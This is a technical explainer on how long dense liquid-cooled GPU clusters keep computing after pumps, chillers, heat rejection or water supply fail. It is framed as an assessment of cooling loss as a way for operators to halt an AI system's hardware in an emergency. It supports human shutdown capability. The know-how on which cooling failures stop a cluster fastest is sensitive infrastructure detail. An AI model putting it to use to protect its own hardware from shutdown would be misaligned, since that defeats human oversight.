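# Cooling loss as a way to halt dense GPU clusters

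## What does cooling do in a GPU cluster, and why might losing it halt one?

A GPU cluster is a large group of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run most AI systems, linked by fast networks so that they work as one computer. Almost all the electricity these chips draw turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to carry out of the building for as long as the chips run. If the equipment fails, the chips get hotter until they slow down, switch off or break. This raises the question of whether operators who wanted to shut down an AI system's hardware in an emergency could stop the system sooner by removing the cooling than by removing the power.

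A chip stops computing when it loses electricity, but without cooling it continues until enough heat has built up to interfere. Many data centers, however, have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through a power cut, and cooling often lacks the same protection. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, a briefing from the research arm of the Uptime Institute, note that most data centers put their computers on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that carries the load until the generators start, but leave the cooling off it to save money. By contrast, NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a template for very large AI sites from the leading maker of GPUs, includes no UPS for either the GPUs or the cooling plant that serves them. At a site built that way, with no other batteries upstream,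 a power cut would stop the chips almost at once.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

The densest clusters now use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid runs through a metal plate (a cold plate) fixed to each processor. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide shows this arrangement in the DGX GB200, a rack (a tall cabinet of computers) with 72 GPUs. The rack holds 18 thin trays of processors and 9 trays of network switches. Pipes called manifolds carry coolant up and down the rack, and branches run from them through the cold plates on the GPUs and the CPUs (general-purpose processors).

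The warmed coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The closed circuit between the CDU and the chips is the chip-side loop. The coolant in this loop never mixes with the building's water, according to Schulz and Ye's *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, written for the data-center company Equinix. Heat passes from the coolant to the water through metal plates inside the CDU. Filters keep the coolant clean, and sensors track its temperature and pressure.

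The facility water loop runs on the other side of those plates and carries heat from the CDUs to the chillers or outdoor coolers. The last step is heat rejection, the release of heat outdoors, and three kinds of machine do most of it. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that uses electricity to move heat from cooler water to somewhere warmer. A cooling tower evaporates water, and the vapor carries heat away. A dry cooler blows outdoor air across finned tubes of hot water, and NVIDIA compares it to a car radiator.

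Heat flows unaided only from hotter things to colder ones. So without a chiller, the chip has to be hotter than its coolant, the coolant hotter than the facility water, and the facility water hotter than the outdoor air. A problem at the outdoor end therefore raises the chip's temperature. If the facility water comes back 10 degrees warmer than it should, the coolant and the chip also end up about 10 degrees warmer at the same power and flow.

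In an air-cooled hall, air handlers chill the room's air and push it to the front of the racks, and small fans inside each server (a single computer in the rack) pull it past the hot parts and out at the back. Davis and Bizo stress that nothing mechanical connects the air handler to the server. Each server draws the cold air it needs from a large shared volume. In a liquid-cooled system, coolant reaches the electronics through a particular set of pipes, so a fault in those pipes or their pumps can affect many machines straight away. In Davis and Bizo's account, this tends to enlarge the failure domain (the set of machines that one fault takes down) and shorten the warning that operators get.

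Some AI hardware still uses air cooling. Young (2025), in *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, describes a rack of 32 GPUs with a liquid-fed heat exchanger in its rear door. The door cools the exhaust as it leaves the rack, but air still cools the chips. The rack is limited to 60 kilowatts (kW).

### What the liquid doesn't reach

A rack with direct-to-chip liquid cooling usually depends on air cooling as well. In the GB200 rack, liquid cools the processors, while fans cool the network cards, storage drives and power supplies. Its successor, the GB300 NVL72, has a similar split. Lenovo, which sells a version of it, lists the optical network modules, drives and power distribution boards as air-cooled, and says liquid removes about 90% of the heat and air about 10%. In a separate breakdown, Lenovo lists 118 kW for liquid and 18 kW for air, and gives the liquid share as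 85%.

The air-cooled parts of one GB300 rack give off 14 to 18 kW of heat. Schulz and Ye recall that a few years ago, operators designed data centers for only 5 to 10 kW per rack. A GB300 rack needs both coolant and cool air, and it can lose either one while the other works normally.

NVIDIA's 2026 product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, goes further. NVIDIA advertises "100% liquid cooling" for it, with no fans in the compute or switch trays, and NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims that "nothing in the server depends on cool air". That claim covers only the server. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a power supply unit for the same rack that has its own variable-speed fans, and NVIDIA's site template keeps air handlers for the remaining equipment. Because the processors and switches no longer need the room's air, a failure of the air handlers threatens less of the machine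 than before.

### How much heat a rack gives off

Manufacturers state rack power as thermal design power (TDP). NVIDIA defines TDP as a level for planning cooling and other infrastructure, not as a prediction of what a given workload will draw. A busy rack may run below its TDP for long stretches, and it may also briefly exceed it. Lenovo, for example, rates the GB300 rack at 135 kW with peaks of up to 155 kW.

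| Rack | GPUs | Power for planning | Where the heat goes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300, air-cooled | 32 | up to 60 kW | Air, then a liquid-fed rear door | Young |
| DGX GB200 | 72 | about 120 kW | Liquid for processors, air for the rest | NVIDIA |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW | About 90% liquid, 10% air | Lenovo |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 kW | Liquid for all compute and switch trays | NVIDIA |

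The air-cooled B300 rack and the GB300 rack use almost the same power per GPU, a little under 2 kW including supporting equipment. Liquid cooling lets the builder fit more than twice as many GPUs into one cabinet. Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, also raises the power per GPU, to about 3.2 kW.

NVIDIA has published two power figures for Vera Rubin, 227 kW and 330 kW, and the lower one is the better figure for heat. NVIDIA uses 227 kW in its account of power management, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for that amount. NVIDIA's site template instead gives a "cabinet TDP" of 330 kW for Vera Rubin and 198 kW for the previous rack design. These larger values look like the capacity of the power supplies, because six of the 33 kW power shelves in Lenovo's GB300 rack make 198 kW and three of Flex's 110 kW shelves make 330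 kW. Neither NVIDIA nor Flex confirms this reading.

### How much coolant that takes

One equation links the heat, the flow and the temperature of the coolant:

Q = m c ΔT

Q is the heat the coolant removes each second, in kilowatts. The flow, m, is the mass of coolant that passes each second. The specific heat, c, is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of coolant by one degree. ΔT is how much the coolant warms between entering and leaving, in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

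A rack that puts 130 kW into its coolant, about as much as a GB300 rack, would need about 3.1 kilograms of pure water a second if the water warmed by 10 K. That is 130 ÷ (4.18 × 10), where 4.18 is water's approximate specific heat in kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin. A 10 K rise is realistic, since TechRadar reports that coolant in NVIDIA's new design enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. Many racks use water with about a quarter propylene glycol, which Lenovo lists for the GB300 as PG25. Its specific heat is nearer 3.9, so the rack would need about 3.3 kilograms a second, or roughly 195 liters a minute. NVIDIA's site template specifies at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, which also gives 195 liters a minute for 130 kW. A Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW would need about 340 liters a minute by the same rule.

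To remove 130 kW with the same 10 K rise, fans would have to push nearly 11 cubic meters of air through the rack every second, more than 3,000 times the volume of the liquid.

If the heat stays at 130 kW and the flow halves, the coolant's temperature rise doubles to 20 K, so coolant that enters at 45°C leaves at 65°C. With no flow, the equation has no steady solution. The heat stays in the chip, the cold plate and the small amount of liquid inside it, and their temperature climbs for as long as the chip draws power.

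### What the chip does about it

When a chip gets too hot, it automatically cuts its clock speed and power, which is called throttling. Clock speed is the rate at which the chip steps through its work, so a throttled chip computes more slowly and gives off less heat. At a higher temperature, the chip or its server switches itself off, which is called thermal shutdown. Davis and Bizo list throttling, thermal shutdown and possible chip damage among the effects of a stopped coolant pump.

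Partial cooling loss may slow an AI system without stopping it. Throttling lowers Q, so a chip can settle at a reduced power that the remaining cooling can handle and keep working slowly. Thermal shutdown happens only when throttling can't compensate for the loss.

Ride-through time is the time between a loss of cooling and the first interruption to computing. It ranges from seconds to hours, depending mostly on which part of the heat path has failed.

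### Four ways to lose cooling

Coolant can stop flowing because the pumps lose power or break down, or because a large leak drains the chip-side loop. Even working chillers and outdoor coolers can't help then, because the heat no longer reaches them. Davis and Bizo rate a total loss of power to the pumps as likely, usually because of a utility outage, and a failure of the pump itself as moderately likely. Operators guard against pump failure with spare pumps and spare CDUs. If those fail too, every rack that shares the affected loop loses cooling. A leak inside a server is different because the water short-circuits and destroys live electronics before they can overheat.

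If instead the chillers or outdoor coolers stop while the pumps keep running, coolant still carries heat away from the chips but can't release it outside, so the facility water warms and the chip-side loop warms with it. The water in the pipes slows this warming by absorbing heat, about 42 megajoules per tonne for a 10 K rise. Some sites add thermal storage, a tank of cooled water that absorbs heat while the chillers are off or restarting. NVIDIA's template relies on the water already in the loop to cover a utility outage until the backup generators start and the cooling plant restarts itself. A plant failure can affect much more equipment than a pump failure, because one plant may serve whole halls, and in NVIDIA's design it also supplies the air handlers.

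Running out of make-up water is a danger only where heat rejection depends on evaporation. Make-up water replaces what a cooling tower evaporates or drains away. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a tower that sheds one megawatt by evaporation alone uses some 13,000 cubic meters a year, or about 3.4 million US gallons. NVIDIA similarly estimates that large facilities use millions of gallons per megawatt annually. If the supply stops, the tower can run on whatever water the site has stored, and after that it loses most of its cooling capacity. Dry coolers avoid the problem, and NVIDIA's template uses them with no evaporation. Supermicro's blueprints for the same Vera Rubin rack include cooling towers, so the rack model doesn't show whether a cluster depends on a water supply.

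Hot weather can also exceed the cooling system's design limit even when all the equipment is working. A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, and in practice the water stays some degrees warmer. This is a large part of the appeal of 45°C coolant, since outdoor air is nearly always cooler than that. HVAC&R News' *New AI infrastructure achieves 45°C breakthrough* quotes Ali Heydari, NVIDIA's director of data center cooling, as saying that some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year, or three to four days. NVIDIA's more cautious planning advice is that a site in Ireland may need some extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year and full mechanical cooling at the peak. Hot weather usually removes only part of the cooling capacity, and an operator can often compensate by running the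 chips at lower power.

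## How long does a chip have once coolant stops flowing?

A busy processor has between a few seconds and half a minute after coolant stops flowing before it starts to throttle, and a modern GPU is probably near the bottom of that range. The range is wide because engineers have published few tests. The most useful experiment stopped the coolant to server CPUs of 160 watts (W) or less, but the GPUs in today's densest racks draw 1,000 W or more. For those GPUs, there are only industry estimates and calculations, which range from under a second to about a minute.

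### The Binghamton experiment

Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, engineers at Binghamton University in New York, published the experiment in 2017 as *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*. They used a rack of 14 Dell servers with Intel processors, which were rated at 160 W in two servers, 95 W in nine and 80 W in three. The servers were originally air-cooled, and the engineers added cold plates to the CPUs but left everything else, including the fans, unchanged. Two pumps in series circulated water mixed with 15% propylene glycol.

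Each run began with five minutes of normal operation. The engineers then switched off both pumps and logged the chips' temperature, power and workload more than once a second. The facility water kept flowing, so only the coolant in the chip-side loop stopped. When the chips reached a set temperature, the engineers restarted the pumps to avoid damaging the servers.

They repeated the test at full load, at 25% load and at idle. They also tried coolant at 45°C, as at a site without chillers, and at 20°C, as at a site with chilled water. The 160 W processors started throttling after the following times.

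| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45°C | Coolant at 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

The idle figures of 305 and 353 seconds are ambiguous. Alkharabsheh and colleagues report them as throttling times, but also write that idle servers didn't throttle and that their power never dropped during the failure. The figures may instead mark when the temperature leveled off. Either way, an idle processor went about five minutes without coolant before any throttling.

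The paper's comparisons between loads don't match its own times either. It gives the time at 25% load as 1.4 times the time at full load, but 56 seconds at 25% load is 2.4 times the 23 seconds at full load. The 1.4 is probably the increase of 33 seconds divided by the full-load time, mislabeled as the ratio of the two times.

Load made more difference than coolant temperature. With 45°C coolant, dropping from full load to a quarter load gained 33 seconds, while supplying coolant 25 degrees colder at full load gained only 11 seconds. Processor power also mattered. In a 60-second failure at full load, the 160 W and 95 W processors throttled and the 80 W ones didn't.

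Cooling loss would slow heavily loaded hardware within seconds, but idle hardware could stay available for five minutes or longer, which is a problem for anyone trying to stop an AI system this way. In another run, the engineers took the work off an overheating processor partway through the failure, and its temperature then stayed within safe limits without any coolant flowing.

As the processors heated up, they leaked more current. At full load with 45°C coolant, this raised their power draw by 6%, which produced still more heat. The server fans also sped up, which probably helped, because about a quarter of the processors' heat was already leaving through the air instead of the coolant. The chips in NVIDIA's fanless Vera Rubin trays would shed much less heat by other routes once the coolant stopped.

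Alkharabsheh and colleagues report that the processors throttled and their temperature leveled off, with no thermal shutdowns before the pumps came back on. These results don't establish their conclusion that a loss of flow could take a data center offline "almost instantaneously". They treat a throttled server as practically useless, which may or may not hold for AI work. The 23 seconds is therefore a ride-through time, and a complete stop would come later, if at all.

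### When only one pump fails

The engineers also switched off one of the two pumps, which cut the flow to about 68% of normal. They ran this test at full load with 45°C coolant, the least favorable combination, and the servers kept running normally. In a separate measurement on one of the 160 W servers, reducing the flow from 1.1 to 0.75 liters a minute raised the chip's temperature from 61.1°C to 61.8°C, well below the 87°C at which it began to throttle.

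This rack had coolant to spare, however. The processor in that measurement drew about 140 W, so it was getting nearly 8 liters a minute per kilowatt. NVIDIA's site template specifies only 1.5, and *4000W Coldplate Technical Brief* (2025), from the cold plate maker CoolIT, gives the same number as the semiconductor industry's recommendation for very powerful chips. Alkharabsheh and colleagues recognized that their result might not generalize. They calculated that if the cooling system held all 42 servers it had room for, each would get 0.32 liters a minute, or 0.22 with one pump out. They expected the chips to run noticeably hotter in that case but to stay below 87°C. Even 0.22 liters a minute is about 1.6 per kilowatt, roughly what a modern rack gets when all its pumps are working.

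If a modern rack lost a third of its flow, it would have about 1 liter a minute per kilowatt left. The coolant would warm by about 15 degrees as it passed through instead of 10, so the chips would run at least 5 degrees hotter, which many could probably tolerate. CoolIT mounted a cold plate on a 4 kW electric heater and found that the coolant captured 97.3% of the heat at 6.06 liters a minute and 93.4% at 4.28. CoolIT was testing its own product under steady conditions and didn't simulate a pump failure, but the result supports the idea that a moderate loss of flow leaves most of the cooling in place, even at very high power. To stop a cluster this way, an operator would have to cut off nearly all the flow.

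### Estimates from the industry

Davis and Bizo estimate how long different kinds of liquid cooling would protect the hardware after the pumps fail. They draw on conversations with vendors and data center operators, and on the Uptime Institute's own consulting engineers.

| Type of cooling | How it works | Estimated time before the failure affects computing |
|---|---|---|
| Single-phase cold plate | Coolant flows through a plate on the chip and stays liquid | Seconds |
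| Two-phase cold plate | Coolant boils in the plate and condenses elsewhere | About 30 to 60 seconds |
| Single-phase chassis immersion | Each server sits in its own small, sealed pool of fluid | Seconds |
| Single-phase tank immersion | Many servers sit in one large tank of fluid | Minutes |

The direct-to-chip systems in NVIDIA's racks use single-phase cold plates, as did the Binghamton system. Davis and Bizo add that chips may have only a few seconds once coolant stops if their cold plates are running close to cooling capacity. They say immersion tanks can often keep computers working for tens of minutes, especially if the fluid starts at a moderate temperature or the servers are only partly loaded.

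A chip has about as long after a large leak as after a pump failure, because both stop fresh coolant from reaching it. For cold plates that use a dielectric fluid, which doesn't conduct electricity, the estimated time is seconds if the coolant stays liquid and about a minute if it boils. A small leak might take hours or days to have any effect.

The shortest estimate comes from Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers. It claims that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit "in under a second" after the pumps lose power. Vertiv gives no data for this, and the claim appears on a page promoting backup power supplies for coolant pumps. On the same page, Vertiv describes the gap between normal operation and shutdown as a matter of seconds and warns that 30 seconds is long enough for permanent damage. Vertiv has a reason to emphasize the worst case because it sells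 the remedy, but the claim may still be true. Whether it is plausible depends on how much material the chip can heat up before it gets too hot.

### A heat balance for a 1,000 W chip

Once the flow stops, the time before the chip throttles is roughly:

t = C × (T_throttle − T_start) ÷ P

C is the heat capacity, the energy, in joules (J), needed to warm the chip and the material around it by one degree. The temperatures are the chip's throttling temperature and its running temperature before the failure. P is the heat that builds up each second, or the chip's power minus any heat that still escapes. *ETCInfer* (2026) describes a scheduling program that uses the same approach to assign AI work to GPUs. The program treats each GPU as one lump of material, multiplies its mass by its specific heat to get C, and estimates how long the GPU can run before it throttles.

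The starting temperature depends on how hot the coolant is and how easily heat gets from the chip into it:

T_start = T_coolant + P × R

R is the thermal resistance, or how many degrees hotter the chip is than the incoming coolant for each watt of heat it gives off. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) applies this relation to whole racks in a program that simulates buildings' energy use. R includes the warming of the coolant as it crosses the plate, so R rises when the flow falls.

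Suppose a 1,000 W chip receives coolant at 45°C and has a thermal resistance of 0.02 degrees per watt, a plausible round number. It runs at 65°C, so if it throttles at 87°C, it has a margin of 22 degrees. DatacenterDynamics' *Accelsius tests ability to cool 4500 watt chips* gives a throttling limit of about 87°C for NVIDIA's H100, an older GPU, and the Binghamton processors happened to have the same limit.

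The heat capacity is harder to estimate because it depends on which materials are included. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) models the chips in NVIDIA's GB200 as silicon 1 millimeter thick. At that thickness, a large GPU die with an area of about 8 square centimeters stores about 1.3 J per degree. If the silicon alone absorbed 1,000 W, it would warm by the full 22-degree margin in about 0.03 seconds.

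The chip stays in contact with its cold plate after the pump stops, so heat keeps spreading into the copper and the coolant trapped in its channels. Half a kilogram of copper stores about 190 J per degree, and 30 milliliters of coolant adds nearly 120. With the chip included, the whole assembly stores roughly 300 J per degree. At 1,000 W, it warms by about 3.3 degrees a second, and the chip throttles after about 6.6 seconds.

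The table shows what happens to those 6.6 seconds when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Time to reach 87°C |
|---|---|
| 1,000 W, 300 J per degree, 45°C coolant | 6.6 seconds |
| Only the silicon absorbs heat | 0.03 seconds |
| Only the silicon and a copper lid absorb heat (40 J per degree) | 0.9 seconds |
| A larger plate holds more coolant (500 J per degree) | 11 seconds |
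| The coolant starts at 20°C | 14 seconds |
| A tenth of the heat still escapes | 7.3 seconds |
| The chip draws 1,200 W | 4.5 seconds |
| The chip draws 250 W | 44 seconds |

A chip that draws less power heats up more slowly and starts at a lower temperature, so cutting its power to a quarter gives it more than six times as long. The 1,200 W row matches the thermal design power that *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* gives for each GPU in the GB200.

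Vertiv's claim of less than a second would be right if the material around a 1,000 W chip stored less than about 45 J per degree, which could happen if the plate made poor contact with the chip and little heat reached the copper. The claim could also be right if the chip was already within about 3 degrees of its limit when the pumps stopped. Neither condition describes a well-built system in normal operation. A claim of "seconds" for single-phase cold plates fits the calculation much better.

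*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) includes a similar calculation for computers in space, with a result at the slow end of the range. A 5 kW module with a mass of 25 kilograms warms by about 0.4 degrees a second after it loses cooling, so a margin of 25 degrees lasts about a minute. The module has about eight times the heat capacity per kilowatt of the chip and plate above, because the calculation assumes that heat spreads through much more of the hardware. In a server on the ground, the case and drives have only a weak thermal connection to the processor, so most of their mass wouldn't help in the first few seconds.

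### Why more coolant doesn't always help

A rack's chip-side loop holds far more coolant than the few milliliters inside each cold plate, but the extra coolant gives the chip more time only while the pump is working. In *HeatCache*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) study GPUs that each have a small, self-contained liquid loop with its own radiator. They divide the system into four parts, which are the chip, its package and cold plate, the coolant, and the radiator. Each part can absorb heat equal to its heat capacity multiplied by the difference between its current temperature and its temperature when the chip throttles. They call the sum of these four amounts the heat budget, which is the energy the loop can still store before the GPU slows down.

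In trials with an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, loops with more coolant better protected the GPU's response times. Moving coolant carries heat from the cold plate to the rest of the loop, so all the coolant can absorb it. Once a pump stops, the coolant in the pipes and reservoir stays put, and the chip heats up almost as if that coolant weren't there.

This also explains the differences among Davis and Bizo's cooling types. In an immersion tank, the fluid surrounds the hardware, and warm fluid rises by itself and draws cooler fluid in behind it. A 1,000 W chip would take nearly 7 minutes to warm 10 kilograms of oil by 20 degrees, if each kilogram takes 2 kJ to warm by one degree. A two-phase cold plate gains time from boiling, which absorbs a lot of heat without raising the temperature. If the fluid takes 150 kJ per kilogram to boil, 200 grams would absorb 1,000 W for 30 seconds. The vapor also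 leaves the plate without a pump.

### Checking the calculation against the experiment

The Binghamton data gives a rough test of this method. The processor drew about 140 W and warmed by 26 degrees, from 61°C to 87°C, in 23 seconds. If all its heat stayed in the chip and plate, they must have stored about 125 J per degree, roughly the same as a third of a kilogram of copper. If a quarter of the heat kept escaping into the air, they stored about 95 J per degree. Either amount is reasonable for a cold plate made for one CPU.

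If that plate sat on the 1,000 W chip from the example, the chip would throttle in under 3 seconds. The example assumes a higher heat capacity because GPUs use bigger packages and plates than a 2017 server CPU needs. But power has risen about sevenfold since that test, and the amount of copper and coolant beside the chip probably hasn't risen as much.

The simple formula overestimates the benefit of colder coolant. With 20°C coolant, the Binghamton processor should have started about 25 degrees cooler, which would nearly double its margin and so its time. In the experiment, the time rose by only 48%. If the same proportion held for the 1,000 W chip, 20°C coolant would add about 3 seconds instead of more than 7. The formula treats the chip, plate and coolant as one lump that warms evenly, but real hardware doesn't warm evenly.

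How much a chip can heat up after coolant stops also varies between machines. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers with H100 GPUs and found that the liquid-cooled GPUs stayed cooler and had steadier temperatures under load. A liquid-cooled chip therefore starts with more margin. Supplying coolant at 45°C saves energy but uses up some of that margin.

The calculation also assumes that the flow stops instantly. A pump that loses power spins down gradually and keeps some coolant moving for a while, probably for a time that depends on the pump's size. A few extra seconds would hardly matter in an immersion tank, but they could be a large part of the total time available to a GPU on a cold plate. If batteries kept the pumps running through a power cut, this spin-down would not occur.

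### The missing measurements

ASHRAE, the professional society for heating, refrigerating and air-conditioning engineers, considers the existing evidence inadequate. In late 2025, it asked research groups to bid for a project of about $350,000 on how direct-to-chip systems fail and how quickly their servers throttle. Bids were due on 15 December, and work would start in April 2026 at the earliest.

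The call for bids cites time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers, meaning that a server takes that long to get about 63% of the way to a new temperature. For liquid-cooled servers, ASHRAE cites throttling about 30 seconds after the flow stops at full load. This figure almost certainly comes from the Binghamton paper, so it doesn't independently support that paper's result. ASHRAE attributes the figure to a National Science Foundation-funded study of servers of up to 160 W, which matches the Binghamton paper.

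The contrast between minutes and seconds is real, but the two figures measure different things. A server that starts close to its temperature limit can throttle well before a full time constant has passed. According to ASHRAE, air-cooled data centers typically had at least a minute, and often several, before a cooling failure forced servers to slow down. The failures also differ, because when the air handlers stop, the server fans keep blowing room air over the chips, and that air takes time to warm. A stopped coolant pump is more like every fan in the server stopping at once.

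David Quirk, the engineer who proposed the project, draws the same contrast between air and liquid cooling in the ASHRAE Journal podcast *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers*. He adds that air-cooled sites used chips of about 300 W, while GPUs have reached 1,000 to 1,500 W.

DatacenterDynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* describes an earlier ASHRAE bulletin that told operators to plan for moving work off servers during a cooling failure. The move has to finish before the first server throttles in the worst failure that the site's design allows for. For a modern GPU, an operator would have to calculate that time or get it from the manufacturer, because the published tests don't include it.

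ASHRAE wants the winning team to model about 30 combinations of conditions and test them in a laboratory where possible. The conditions include the server's power and heat capacity, the temperature of the incoming coolant (20°C to 50°C), and how much it warms on its way through. The team would also vary the share of heat removed by liquid instead of air, and repeat the comparison between full and partial pump failure to see whether the Binghamton pattern holds for high-power chips.

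As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a loss-of-flow test on a current GPU. Recent hardware tests tend to measure how much heat a working cooling system can remove. In the test DatacenterDynamics reported, for example, the cooling company Accelsius fitted two-phase cold plates to a server with four H100s and kept the coolant flowing throughout. The hottest GPU stayed below its throttling limit with 40°C water. ASHRAE's project would come much closer to showing how long a chip has without flow, but it calls for chips of up to 1,000 W, and the GPUs in the GB200 already exceed that.

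## How long does a cluster have when chillers, heat rejection or water supply fail?

If coolant keeps flowing but can't release its heat outdoors, a cluster usually has minutes instead of seconds, because the water in the building's pipes absorbs the heat first. A large tank of cold water can extend this to hours. Losing the mains water supply takes longer still to have an effect, because a site with cooling towers can run until its stored water is gone, and a site with dry coolers needs almost no water.

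### How fast the building's water warms

Consider a hall whose computers give off 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, about as much as 74 GB300 racks. The chillers stop, but the pumps in both loops keep running. The time the facility water takes to warm by a given amount is:

t = m c ΔT ÷ (Q − Q_out)

Here m is the total mass of water in the loop instead of its flow, ΔT is the water's temperature rise since the failure, and Q_out is the heat the plant still removes. If the loop holds 50 cubic meters (50,000 kilograms) of water and the plant removes no heat, the water warms by 10 K in 50,000 × 4.18 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 209 seconds, or about 3.5 minutes. Each further degree takes another 21 seconds. A 200-cubic-meter tank of thermal storage would add about 14 minutes for the same 10 K rise. The Uptime Institute (2023) similarly says that data centers in general can tolerate a cooling failure for minutes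 rather than seconds.

Fifty cubic meters is fairly small by one rule of thumb. In *The Heat Is On But The CRACs Are Off... Now What?*, Dickens (2013) assumed 10 US gallons of chilled water per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW). At that ratio, a 10 MW hall would hold about 108 cubic meters, which would take 7.5 minutes to warm by 10 K. But Dickens was modeling an air-cooled hall, where the water warmed by only 5.6 K on each pass. A liquid-cooled hall with a 10 K rise needs little more than half the flow for the same cooling, so its pipes can be narrower and hold less water.

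How much warming the computers can tolerate depends on the hardware. The 1,000 W chip in the earlier example could tolerate coolant 22 K warmer than its normal 45°C. At 21 seconds a degree, the coolant would warm that much in 7.7 minutes. Air-cooled equipment may tolerate less warming. In a server room simulated in *Thermal Performance Evaluation of a Data Center Cooling System under Fault Conditions*, the air reaching the servers stayed within ASHRAE's range of 18–27°C as long as the chilled water was no warmer than 17°C. That is 10 K warmer than the water in a loop that normally supplies it at 7°C. If one plant serves both the CDUs and the air handlers, the network cards and drives in a GB300 rack could overheat before its GPUs do.

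Water in a real loop travels around in order, whereas the formula assumes it is evenly mixed. With a 10 K rise, the hall's pumps move about 239 kilograms a second, so one lap of the 50-cubic-meter loop also takes 209 seconds. When the chillers stop, roughly half the water is already warm because it is returning from the CDUs. It passes through the idle chillers without losing heat, so the CDUs would receive water at the normal temperature for about half a lap, or 1 minute 45 seconds, and then water 10 K warmer all at once. A second jump of 10 K would follow 3.5 minutes later.

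Pipe layout matters for the same reason. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes the engineering firm Cundall's simulations of a ring-shaped network. The chillers closest to the load received warm water and passed it on sooner than those in the middle of the ring.

A partial failure leaves much more time, because the water absorbs only the heat that the plant can't remove. If the plant loses a fifth of its capacity, 2 MW goes into the water instead of 10, and a 10 K rise takes 17 minutes. If the operator also cuts the computing load by a fifth, the water stops warming. Dickens describes a mild partial failure after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, at a New York data center run by Zayo. Generator trouble forced the staff to shut down part of the cooling, and the air temperature passed 100°F (38°C). The staff brought in fans, opened windows and switched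 off some equipment, and no customer lost service.

### What happens when the pumps stop as well

The water in the pipes can protect the cluster for minutes, but only while it keeps flowing through the CDUs. If a site's batteries support only the computers, a power cut stops the facility pumps as well as the chillers.

Cundall used its own software, which simulates a chilled-water system second by second, to model a total loss of mains power at a site with dense liquid-cooled racks and at a less dense one. Its engineers varied the amount of thermal storage and ran the model with and without a UPS for the mechanical equipment. Wild reports that in a case with neither a UPS nor storage, temperatures rose above ASHRAE's limits within seconds.

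Once the facility pumps stop, most of the building's cold water can no longer absorb the cluster's heat. If the CDUs still have power, the chip-side loops can absorb some heat, but they hold much less liquid. If they held 10 cubic meters between them, the coolant would, by a heat balance, warm by 10 K in about 40 seconds. Davis and Bizo add that dielectric coolants shorten this time because they store less heat than water. If the CDU pumps stop too, the chips have only between a few seconds and half a minute, as after any loss of flow.

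In Cundall's model, putting the distribution pumps and fan-wall units (large air handlers) on a UPS delayed the temperature rise and slightly shortened the time spent above the limits. Thermal storage made the biggest difference, because a tank adds cold water to the loop, while pumps on a UPS can only circulate what is already there. With the tank size the designers had proposed, temperatures at every CDU's water inlet and at the server inlets stayed within acceptable limits throughout the failure.

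Cundall checked the model against a live test of a mains power loss in October 2025. The simulated water temperatures at the storage tanks' inlets and outlets were within 0.2°C of the measured ones, which is good evidence that the model simulates the tanks accurately. The comparison covered only the tanks, so it does little to support the claim that an unprotected site overheats within seconds. Wild doesn't publish the tank volumes or exact times, and Cundall sells this kind of modeling.

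Intel's *Thermal Storage System Provides Emergency Data Center Cooling* (2010) describes tanks that feed water into the chilled-water supply lines if the main chillers stop. During an actual power outage, the tanks kept a high-density data center cool enough to avoid costly damage to its servers.

### Why chillers are slow to restart

When generators take over from the mains, pumps and fans can restart within seconds, but chillers take minutes. Dickens worked out a timeline for an air-cooled hall with generators but no storage tank and no UPS for the cooling equipment.

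| Time after the power cut | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The first generator comes online |
| 30 seconds | Chilled water and room air are moving again |
| 45 seconds | The chillers have power and begin their restart sequence |
| 1.5 minutes | Warm water reaches the air handlers |
| 4.5 minutes | The standby chiller reaches full capacity |
| 7.5 minutes | All the chillers reach full capacity |
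| 8.5 minutes | Water at its normal temperature reaches the air handlers |

Between 30 seconds and 1.5 minutes after the failure, the cold water still in the pipes fully cools the hall. Dickens says this cooling lasts one to five minutes, depending on the size of the system. The pipes then fill with warm water, which can take up to 10 minutes to clear. In the denser of his two cases, there was no airflow for the first 30 seconds, and the air entering the servers passed 38°C in that time. That hall had only about 4.5 kW per rack, a thirtieth of the GB300's 135 kW.

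Trane (2020), a chiller manufacturer, lists several reasons chillers take time to restart. The controller has to reboot, oil pressure affects how soon the machine can run, and a timer enforces a gap between stopping and starting. The chiller then needs time to work up to full load. Trane's *Air-cooled chillers deliver Rapid Restart™ capability* (2024) reports that a model with a fast-restart feature reaches full load in about 250 seconds, compared with 15 minutes to reach 80% load without the feature.

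Those figures come from the manufacturer, but they show how small the margins can be. The 50-cubic-meter loop warms by 10 K in 209 seconds, about 40 seconds before the fast chiller reaches full load. The loop and the 200-cubic-meter tank together last about 17 minutes, slightly longer than the slower chiller needs to reach 80%.

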